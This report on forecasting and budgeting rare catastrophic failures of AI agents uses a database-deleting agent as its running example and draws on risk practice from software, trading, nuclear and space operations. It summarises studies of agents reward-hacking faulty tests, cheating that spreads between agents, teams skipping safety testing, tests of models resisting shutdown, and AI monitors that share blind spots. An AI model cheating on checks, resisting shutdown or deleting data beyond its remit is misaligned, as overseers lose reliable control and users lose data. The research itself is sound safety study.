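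Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by a constant, where p is the worst prompt's probability of failure. Suppose p is 1 in 22,000 for the worst of 100 prompts (−log p = 10) and 1 in 3,000 for the worst of 1,000 (−log p = 8). The ratio is 0.8, so the forecast −log p for the worst of 10,000 is 6.4, which is a probability of about 1 in 600. For the worst of 100,000, the forecast probability is about 1 in 170.

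The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 requests for each. Using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, they made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results over 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and were off by a factor of about 50 on average. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts from 1,000 requests of the cumulative probability of a harmful answer across all the requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 300.

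These forecasts need elicitation probabilities, which can take a lot of sampling to measure. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, but that misses every other way of giving the same instructions. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of any harmful answer using importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, if the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each such answer is 5,000 times more likely than under the original model, the original's rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000.

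Researchers tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it was sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling generally matched the results of this brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The brute-force estimates were noisy for the rarest answers, since an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 occurs on average only once in 10,000 samples.

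Innocent rewording could shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the risk from one request rose from about 1 in a million to 19% when another model paraphrased it. A company that measured p for one wording of its deletion instructions would therefore know little about p for the next employee's wording.

Neither study measured agents performing real actions. Jones and colleagues came closest with multiple-choice questions about whether a model would, for example, resist being shut down. Across 100,000 sets of developer instructions, they predicted the highest probability of the bad choice with an average error of 5 percentage points. But they acknowledge that choosing an answer in a test is different from running a command. They also assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same source, and extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000.

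A developer could adapt both methods to deletions by collecting 1,000 realistic situations and measuring the chance of a wrong delete command in each. Judging the outcome might be easier than with text, because a program can compare the database before and after. But the forecasts would cover only the command, and its effect depends on the environment it runs in. In the DataTalks.Club deletion, Terraform's "destroy" command was catastrophic because an old state file had replaced the current one.

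Importance sampling is also harder for long tasks, because the importance weights multiply at every step and a few samples can come to dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues sketch an extension to conversations that uses a simulated user. An agent would need a simulated file system, database and cloud account as well. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which most companies renting a model don't have.

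Even if the forecasts carried over perfectly, a tenfold error could change the decision. With a forecast of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss per deletion could be anywhere from $1 to $100, and the benefit is $20.

### Near misses and fault trees

A company can learn about rare failures from the more common events that lead to them. Suppose the agent lists the records it is about to delete in a dry run, and a reviewer removes any that it selected wrongly. Each record removed is a near miss. If the reviewer catches ten in 10,000 deletions, the agent selects wrongly about once in 1,000. The company can then plant 1,000 wrong records in the lists and count how many the reviewer overlooks. If the reviewer overlooks ten, p is about 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. This takes 11,000 trials instead of 300,000, and ten events are enough to estimate each rate to within about a factor of two.

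A fault tree extends this reasoning to every known way a failure can happen. The analyst starts from the loss and works backwards to its causes, multiplying probabilities where several things must go wrong together and adding them where any one is enough. If a corrupted index also causes a needed record to be deleted once in 200,000 deletions, without appearing in the dry run, the total probability rises to 1.5 in 100,000.

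The multiplication is valid only if the reviewer's 1% miss rate applies to the agent's real mistakes. If a mislabelled date column misleads them both, the reviewer might miss half of the wrong selections, and p would be 1 in 2,000. A tree also omits any route to failure that nobody has thought of. An analyst at PocketOS might well have left out an agent finding an access token in an unrelated file. Developers of self-driving cars have similar trouble relating near misses to accidents, which Bishop and colleagues call a major concern. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes combining tests, field data and near misses into an explicit level of confidence, with separate failure probabilities for different situations. A deletion agent would then have separate estimates for old logs and billing records.

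### Why incident reports give no rate

The same number of published incidents could reflect very different failure rates, depending on how many actions agents attempted, and nobody publishes that total. Cyera's catalogue of 188 harmful cases would imply a rate of about 1 in 53,000 if agents had performed 10 million comparable actions, and 1 in 53 million if they had performed 10 billion. Anthropic's sample shows what share of its customers' tool calls appeared irreversible, but not how many such calls all agents made or how many of them caused a loss.

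The count of failures is unreliable too. Companies have reasons to keep losses private, while a founder's post about a wiped database can reach the news within days. Reports could increase because agents have become more dangerous, because more of them are in use, or because journalists have become more interested. The reported incidents are still useful for building a fault tree, because they reveal routes to failure that an analyst might otherwise miss.

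Controlled tests avoid the problem by recording every run. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from workplace agents, states which runs each rate is divided by. It calculates margins of error by resampling 76 source tasks, so that many variants of one task don't count as independent evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an invented example of a suitable log for a self-driving car's safety monitor. The log contains 50,000 decisions, of which 49,996 were correct, two were needless interventions and two were missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would hide the difference between the two kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad show that even a deliberately cautious use of such data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

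A company can keep an equivalent log for its own agent. It should count every deletion, including the safe ones, and note the type of record, the model version, and whether each error removed something needed or merely left something behind.

### Acting when p is uncertain by a factor of a hundred

After all this work, the company may know only that p lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The expected loss per deletion is then between $1 and $100. The agent can go ahead with any deletion worth more than $100 and skip any worth less than $1, because a better estimate would not change either decision.

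For a $20 deletion, a risk-neutral company should use the average of p, not the middle of its range. On a logarithmic scale, the middle is 1 in 100,000, which gives an expected loss of $10 and makes the deletion look worthwhile. But if p is spread evenly on that scale, its average is about 1 in 46,500, because the high values raise the average more than the low values reduce it. The expected loss is then $21.50, so the deletion loses money on average.

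Testing can reverse that decision fairly quickly. About 2,500 realistic test deletions without a failure would bring the expected loss down to $20. After 10,000 it would be about $16, and after 100,000 about $5. Reversing the decision takes much less testing than the rule of three requires, because the company started with evidence that p was no higher than 1 in 10,000.

A firm that caps its yearly chance of failure at 1% could allow 1,000 deletions a year under the middle estimate, about 470 under the average and only 100 under the worst case. If one failure would bankrupt the firm, it should start with 100 and raise the limit as it completes more deletions without a failure.

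Reducing the loss is often the best response, because it helps whatever p is. If the company can restore a deleted record for $20,000, the expected loss is at most $2 for any p in the range. Even with the backup that fails one time in twenty, it is at most $6.90. The agent can then make the $20 deletions without a better estimate of p. If it has no usable backup and no realistic test results, it should hold off on the deletions and ask its principal, giving the whole range of p, not just the middle.

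## What changes when many agents can fail together?

Suppose a company runs a fleet of 1,000 copies of the record-deleting agent, and each copy makes ten deletions. Every deletion has the usual 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 million loss. In one case, all failures are independent. In the other, the agents work in ten rounds, and each round has a 1 in 100,000 chance that a single trigger, such as a corrupted index, makes all 1,000 fail at once.

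| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Typical loss when there is one | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | $316,000 | $10 million |

Testing a single agent could not distinguish the fleets, because p is the same in both. In 95% of the cases where the independent fleet has a loss, it has only one.

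A risk-neutral principal that could pay for any outcome would be indifferent between the fleets. For other principals, the answer depends on how many losses they can survive:

| Losses the firm can survive | Chance of ruin, independent failures | Chance of ruin, shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| One | 0.47% | 0.01% |
| Two | 0.015% | 0.01% |
| Three | 0.0004% | 0.01% |

Independent failures are a far greater danger than a shared trigger to a ten-person firm that cannot survive one loss. But a firm that can survive three losses should worry more about the shared trigger, which is about 26 times as likely as independent failures to ruin it. A risk budget that limits only the chance of any failure would not account for this danger, so a larger firm also needs a limit on how much it can lose at once.

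The firm's interests may also differ from other people's. A firm worth $4 million can lose no more than that, so the shared trigger costs it only $400 on average, compared with about $100,000 for independent failures. Its customers, lenders and insurers would bear the rest of the $1 billion loss.

### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or trigger makes several agents or safeguards fail together. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) separates the cause from the coupling factor, the condition that lets the cause affect several components. In the PocketOS deletion, the cause was a mistaken delete command, and the coupling factor was that this command could destroy both the live database and its backups.

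Most fleets fall somewhere between full independence and a shared trigger. Fleming's beta-factor model describes them by splitting a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a common-cause part:

λ = λ_independent + λ_common

β = λ_common / λ

Beta is the share of failures that have a common cause. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values for components that share their environment, design or maintenance. With a beta of 10%, the fleet would have an 8.6% chance of isolated losses and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $1 billion. The possible $1 billion loss would account for a tenth of the expected loss.

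The model assumes that a common cause disables the whole group. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes the alpha-factor model, which gives a separate probability to the failure of exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. This model suits a fault that affects only some of the agents, but engineers usually have little data for estimating those probabilities.

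Beta matters even more for safeguards. If two checks each miss 1% of errors and their misses are independent, they both miss the same error 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of their misses share a cause, that cause makes both checks miss 0.1% of errors. Each check also misses 0.9% of errors for its own reasons, and these independent misses coincide on about 0.008% of errors. Together, the checks miss about 0.11% of errors, roughly ten times as many as independent checks would.

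Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this model to AI auditors that share a model or other components with the agent they audit. If γ is the probability of a shared miss and q is the probability that a check misses an error for its own reasons, the chance that an error gets past k checks is:

γ + (1 − γ)q^k

Adding checks reduces only the second term, so the total can't fall below γ. In the example, a hundred checks with the same blind spot would still miss 0.1% of errors. Pairing one of them with an independent check that misses 5% would reduce the total to 0.05%, even though the new check misses five times as many errors by itself.

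The earlier near-miss estimate of p, 1 in 100,000, came from multiplying the agent's rate of wrong selections (1 in 1,000 deletions) by the reviewer's rate of missing planted errors (1%). If that reviewer is an AI using the same model as the agent, and a tenth of the agent's mistakes come from a misunderstanding that both share, p is about 1 in 9,200. The expected loss per deletion then rises from $10 to $109, far above the $20 benefit.

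Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a shared portion of 90% for an auditor from the same model family, which would raise the expected loss to about $900. They chose 90% as an illustration and did not measure it. A company can get a better estimate for its own reviewer by testing the reviewer on the agent's past mistakes, since planted errors may not include the ones both systems overlook.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

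In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers each write the same missile-launch program without consulting each other, and found that the programs failed together much more often than they would by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. Of those inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

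Many of the failures came from the same geometrical mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle enclosing three points, but many calculated the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger. Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 times for the worst group.

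Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, which was right 90.5%.

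A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item on average. Differences in difficulty between items explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so using different families reduced the correlation but left most of it.

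*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that the estimated excess agreement between models can shrink almost to zero, depending on what the analyst counts as independent. That choice matters for explaining why models agree, but a company can measure how often two checks miss the same error without settling it. In a study of dangerous agent actions, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two AI checks each missed 10.5% and both missed the same 5.2%, while a fixed set of rules and an AI check missed actions almost independently.

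Studies of code review give mixed evidence on whether a second model helps. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other model, which may simply have been the better reviewer.

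A different kind of reviewer can also help. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64% of those they had missed. The AI was therefore more likely to miss bugs that the humans had also missed, but it still found most of them.

### When agents influence each other

The beta-factor model treats a common cause as external to the components it affects, but agents that read each other's work can also spread a failure themselves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by cheating instead of doing the task. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and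 agents could report the faulty test instead.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automated system had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Shared instructions could also prompt cheating without an example to copy. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

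Vaid then placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Without warnings from honest agents, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, as did 2% of those without one.

Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. The reviewer used the same model as the workers but approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so it did not share their failure in this case. But 172 workers then saw the cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, and 59 of them cheated anyway.

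The effect depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem. Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem, the results don't give a rate for deletion agents. But they show why a rate measured on isolated agents may not apply to a team. If one agent skipped the dry run and the shared log recorded the job as accepted, others might start skipping it too.

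Agents may also check less when they are part of a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models and about 30 runs for each arrangement. One task was to write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both.

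With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap, but the researchers did not experimentally vary these behaviours, so they could not establish that the differences caused the gap.

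A second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on it, at 3 points. Little of the difference on this task came from less testing and fixing. Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and peer review did not reliably help on either task. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of the system, and to have the manager write a safety document for the team.

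When a company adds a second reviewer, the first may therefore become less careful. If each reviewer misses 1% of problems when working alone but 10% when relying on the other, the two together miss 1% even if their misses are independent, which is no better than one reviewer working alone.

### Varied models, staggered rollouts and pauses

Using different models protects a sequence of checks more than it protects a fleet of agents. A mistake gets past the checks only if they all miss it, so fewer mistakes get through when the checks are less likely to miss the same ones. In a fleet, each agent does its own work, and any of them can cause a loss.

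Suppose the company divides its 1,000 agents equally among four models, each with an independent trigger. The chance of a mass failure rises from 0.01% to 0.04%, while the typical loss falls from $1 billion to $250 million. The expected loss does not change, so the split protects the company only if it can survive a $250 million loss but not a $1 billion one.

The change may even raise the expected loss, because three of the models may be worse than the company's first choice. If each of those three has a p of 2 in 100,000, the fleet's expected loss rises from $100,000 to $175,000. The company must also test four models. By the rule of three, showing that each has a p below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean deletions per model, or 1.2 million in total.

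Different models can still fail for the same reason. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes reviewers that share a model from reviewers that share a source of data. In the DataTalks.Club deletion, a second model reading the same outdated state file might have approved the same command. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a reviewer can also pick up a misunderstanding from the first agent's explanation. Withholding that explanation and checking the records against a separate source may therefore reduce shared failures more than changing the model does.

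The company should also measure how often its reviewers miss the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that separate organisations can meet formal standards of independence while using the same model and sharing its blind spots. If two reviewers each miss 10 of 1,000 wrong records and their misses are independent, they will share 0.1 misses on average. Two or more shared misses would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 200 such tests.

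The company must also count false alarms. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed their own and each other's code. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, and the strict reviewers rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs. A strict reviewer might miss fewer errors but stop much of the useful work.

A staggered rollout limits how many agents a new fault can reach. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. If an update makes every agent fail on its first deletion, trying it on ten agents first limits the loss to $10 million instead of $1 billion. But if the update affects only one agent in 100, a trial of ten has less than a 10% chance of including an affected agent. The company would need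 a trial of about 300 to have a 95% chance.

A staggered rollout delays the benefits of the work, and the company must wait long enough between stages for failures to become visible. A one-day trial gives little protection if nobody notices a missing record for three months. A successful trial also does not protect against a trigger that appears later, such as an index that becomes corrupted after the whole fleet has adopted the update.

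A pause after the first failure helps when the fault would otherwise keep causing losses. It comes too late if all 1,000 agents fail within a second. If failures are known to be independent and the company can afford them, it has no reason to pause, because each further deletion still gains it $10 on average.

The company will rarely know which situation it is in. Suppose it estimates a 1% chance that the fleet has a hidden fault that raises p to 1 in 1,000. Before the first round of 1,000 deletions, the expected loss is $19,900, just below the $20,000 benefit. If exactly one deletion fails in that round, the chance of a hidden fault rises to 27% and the expected loss in the next round rises to about $280,000, so the fleet should stop until someone finds the cause.

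Without a hidden fault, a fleet that does one round a day will have a failure on about one day in 100. Each day's pause then costs the company $10,000 in lost net benefits, far less than the $1 million that another round under a hidden fault would cost on average.

Software outside the agents should enforce the pause. In Vaid's experiments, 82% of agents cheated despite an honest teammate's warning when the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the record carried no label. The company should therefore stop the fleet before the shared log marks a bad deletion as successful, and correct the log before restarting the agents.

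## How do operations engineers set and spend risk budgets?

Operations engineers run systems such as websites, power stations and satellite fleets, where the same hazards come up every day. Many work to a risk budget, which may limit losses as well as probabilities. Software engineers usually count failures that have already happened against the budget. Nuclear and launch engineers count the predicted chance of a disaster, because they cannot wait for disasters to happen to learn how likely they are.

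| Practice | Unit | Period | Who sets the limit | What uses it up | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software error budget | Failed requests or minutes of downtime | Four weeks to a quarter | The company running the service | Failures that have happened | The team slows or stops releases |
| Broker's trading limit | Money at stake | Often one day | The broker, under a regulator's rule | Each new order | Software rejects further orders |
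| Nuclear maintenance | Added probability of core damage | One maintenance job | Industry guidance that the regulator endorses | Time with equipment out of service | The plant adds precautions or does not start |
| Rocket launch | Expected casualties | One launch | The regulator | The predicted risk of the flight | The operator changes the plan or does not launch |
| Satellite avoidance | Predicted probability of collision | One encounter | The satellite's operator | Staying on course | The satellite moves |

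### Error budgets in software

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is Google's approach to running online services. The company sets a target for how often a service should work, and the error budget is the gap between that target and 100%. A service with a 99.9% target may be down for 43 minutes every 30 days, as Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) explain in *Understanding error budget overspend*. A company can count failed requests instead of minutes of downtime. In Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

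Google doesn't aim for 100% reliability because the last fractions of a percent cost more than they are worth. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering, points out that someone using a phone that works 99% of the time cannot tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% one. In the chapter's example, raising the availability of a service with $1 million in revenue from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in another $900, so the improvement is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

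Product managers set the reliability target, usually for a quarter, and monitoring software measures performance against it. Developers may release new versions as long as some of the budget remains. This gives them a reason to care about reliability, which might otherwise concern only the engineers who deal with outages. Failures the developers did not cause also count against the budget. If a network outage uses up half the quarter's budget, they have only the other half left to risk on releases.

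Under Thurgood's policy for a game service, if failures over the preceding four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. It resumes releases when the service is back within its target. According to the policy, changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, so halting them should make failures less frequent.

The cause of the overspend determines what the team works on during the halt. The team must work on reliability if its own bug or mistake caused the overspend. It may keep developing new features if the cause was a company-wide network problem or a service run by another team that has already frozen releases. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget requires a written review with at least one top-priority repair. If people disagree about the calculation or the response, the chief technology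 officer decides.

The budget period affects how long a freeze lasts. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, recommend a rolling budget, which always covers the last 30 days, over one that resets each calendar month. Under the monthly budget, a large outage on the first day could stop releases for the whole month, while the same outage on day 28 might have no effect because the budget is about to reset. Under the rolling budget, each failure counts for 30 days, whatever its date.

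### Do teams stop when the budget runs out?

In Niall Murphy's interview *In Conversation*, Ben Treynor Sloss, the Google executive who coined the term SRE, said that when a service exceeds its allowed downtime, the company stops all launches except urgent fixes until the service has made up the lost time. He added that this happens very rarely. Developers check each other's work because nobody wants a colleague's badly tested feature to block their own launch.

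Google's advice to its customers is more flexible. Hilton and colleagues call a freeze a last resort and suggest first moving more staff time to reliability, perhaps from 5% of the work to 50%. They acknowledge that a month-long freeze after one severe outage "may not be acceptable". For features that cannot wait, they propose a "silver bullet", a rarely used right to override the freeze. The team must then review why it needed the override. They also warn that developers who keep writing features during a freeze build up a backlog. They expect unusually many failures in the week after a freeze for an event such as Black Friday, when the delayed changes reach users.

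The software company GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* sets a gentler policy. Each group of developers has a target of 99.95%, which allows about 20 minutes of failure in 28 days. A group that misses its target must commit to improving reliability and treat new features as secondary. GitLab "may" restrict feature work further only if the group misses its target three months in a row. Groups can also apply for a temporary exception, even for repairs that nobody has yet agreed to fund. One group working on a long-term redesign received a target of 99.79%, which allows about 85 minutes.

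A team can overspend its error budget by more than a release freeze can repair. Murphy (2022), an editor of Google's SRE book who became a critic of parts of the method, describes such a case in *What SRE Could Be*. Murphy reports having seen a team use up its budget for the next twenty years, and says that nobody knows how to respond when this happens. With a 99.9% target, a single outage of just over a week would use up that much. Murphy suggests that companies could set reliability targets without error budgets until someone works out a response.

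Surveys give only indirect evidence of how engineers use risk budgets. In Google's 2020 survey (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020, *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*), 90% of respondents with reliability targets took some action after missing one. For 55%, the only response was internal and without disciplinary consequences, which could mean either a freeze or just a meeting. Only 12% reviewed their targets after exceeding an error budget. In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), 24% of respondents said their teams actively used reliability targets or error budgets to detect or reduce performance problems, compared with 67% who used dashboards or alerts.

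None of this shows how often teams stop releasing after they overspend their error budgets. Treynor Sloss described a company where the reliability team had the authority to block a launch, whereas GitLab's rules leave much more to negotiation. A negotiable error budget does not guarantee that a team will stop releasing, though it may still improve the team's decisions.

### Limits on automated trading

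The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires automatic controls designed to block any order that would exceed a pre-set limit on credit or capital. The limits apply to the total for each customer and for the broker itself.

The rule doesn't fix a dollar amount. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), brokers should set each limit using reasonable business judgement, after looking into the customer's finances and trading patterns. They should record their reasons and keep checking that the limit is appropriate. Only the broker can adjust the limit during the day. If carrying out a trade involves any electronic system, the control must be automated. The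 broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

Matrix Executions (2022), a broker, describes a limit on the total daily value for each client. Once a client reaches it, the broker rejects every order that would increase the total. The limit resets overnight.

A trading limit caps the money at stake, and the broker can set it without estimating the probability of an error. This makes it useful against unforeseen faults. It restricts the size of a loss but not how often losses happen, so a client who loses the full amount on Monday can trade up to the limit again on Tuesday.

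A limit is of little use if it isn't connected to anything, as Knight Capital showed in 2012. Knight was handling about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes how a software update went wrong.

Knight had changed its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The new code reused an on/off setting that had activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signaled to the function when an order was complete, without testing the function again. When Knight installed the new router in late July 2012, a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

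Knight had installed the update in stages, but this did not reveal the fault because no orders used the new setting until 1 August. That morning, the setting activated the old function on the eighth server. The function did not detect that the original orders were already complete, so it kept sending small orders to the market. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell, and losing more than $460 million.

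Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these unwanted positions appeared, but the limit was not linked to any control that could stop orders. Staff had to watch a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, issued no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Over the 45 minutes, the positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a person who knew the limit and was watching the screen would have had about a second to react.

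Staff had also missed an earlier chance to find the fault. Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. One of Knight's trading groups did have a system that automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, so the firm knew how to build one. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

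### Nuclear maintenance

Maintenance makes a nuclear plant safer in the long run, but it often means switching off a pump or generator that the plant might need in an emergency. US rules require operators to assess and manage this temporary risk before they start the work. The industry's guideline, NUMARC 93-01, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorses, includes a way to calculate it.

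The calculation starts from a model of the whole plant, built from fault trees like those described earlier. The model estimates the yearly rate of core damage, meaning overheating severe enough to damage the fuel, first in normal operation and then with the equipment out of service. The maintenance job uses up:

(rate during maintenance − normal rate) × duration in years

The guideline's 2018 revision divides the result into three bands. Below 1 in a million, the plant can use its normal work controls. Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, it should also consider risks that the model leaves out and take extra precautions, such as protecting the backup equipment or shortening the job. Above 1 in 100,000, it should not normally choose to begin the job. The thresholds for a large early release of radiation are ten times stricter.

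Suppose a plant has a normal core damage rate of 2 in 100,000 a year, which rises to 12 in 100,000 while a pump is out of service. The difference is 1 in 10,000 a year. A seven-day repair therefore adds:

0.0001 × 7/365 = 0.0000019

The added risk is about 1.9 in a million, so the plant should take extra precautions. If staff could finish in three and a half days, the added risk would be just under 1 in a million and normal controls would be enough. The job would have to last more than 36 days to exceed the upper limit.

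Whether jobs overlap matters as well as how long they take. Suppose taking a second pump out of service alone also adds 1 in 10,000 a year to the core damage rate, but taking both pumps out raises the rate to 3 in 1,000 a year. Servicing them on separate days, one day each, adds about 0.5 in a million to the risk of core damage. Servicing both on the same day adds about 8 in a million, roughly 15 times as much, because each pump is the other's backup. A budget that assigned a fixed amount of risk to each pump would not account for this difference.

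A limit on total risk could also allow a very dangerous situation if it were brief. At a core damage rate of 1 in 10 a year, a plant could operate for 50 minutes before the accumulated probability of core damage reached 1 in 100,000. The guideline therefore advises plants to think carefully before entering any condition with a rate above 1 in 1,000 a year, however briefly. An agent's risk budget may need a similar limit on how fast it is used, because a fleet that uses up a year's allowance in ten minutes leaves nobody time to find out that the risk estimate was wrong.

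### Rocket launches and satellites

In 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted a rule, 14 CFR 450.101, that limits the danger commercial rocket launches pose to the public. The rule limits expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure, to 1 in 10,000 per launch for the general public. It also limits the risk to any one person to 1 in a million.

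The operator lists the ways the flight could fail, multiplies the probability of each failure by the average number of casualties it would cause, and adds the results. Suppose a rocket has a 2% chance of breaking up over an inhabited area, and the debris would then injure or kill 0.005 people on average. The flight has 0.0001 expected casualties, which is exactly the limit. If the total were higher, the operator would have to change the route, choose another time or reduce the chance of failure before launching.

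A 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty and a 1 in a million chance of 100 casualties have the same number of expected casualties. The FAA's rule has separate requirements for unlikely failures that could injure many people, so that an operator can't justify the risk of a mass disaster by its low probability alone.

The public limit applies to each launch, with no cap on the yearly total. If 200 launches a year each used the full allowance, the expected number of casualties would be 0.02 a year, or about one every 50 years. With 2,000 launches a year, it would be one every five years, although every launch would still comply.

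Satellite operators face a much larger number of small risks. When tracking data shows that a satellite will pass close to another object, software estimates the probability of a collision, and the operator moves the satellite if that probability exceeds a threshold, commonly 1 in 10,000. SpaceX's Starlink satellites make these moves automatically. The company first used a threshold of 1 in 100,000 and had lowered it to about 3 in 10 million by 2025.

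SpaceX reported 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres to the US Federal Communications Commission for the six months to the end of May 2025, a pace of nearly 290,000 a year. If each was a response to a collision risk of at least 3 in 10 million, a year of these encounters would have produced at least 0.087 collisions on average had the satellites stayed on course. Risks that are negligible in a single encounter would thus have added up to a collision about every 11 years, and probably more often, since many encounters would have carried a risk well above 3 in 10 million.

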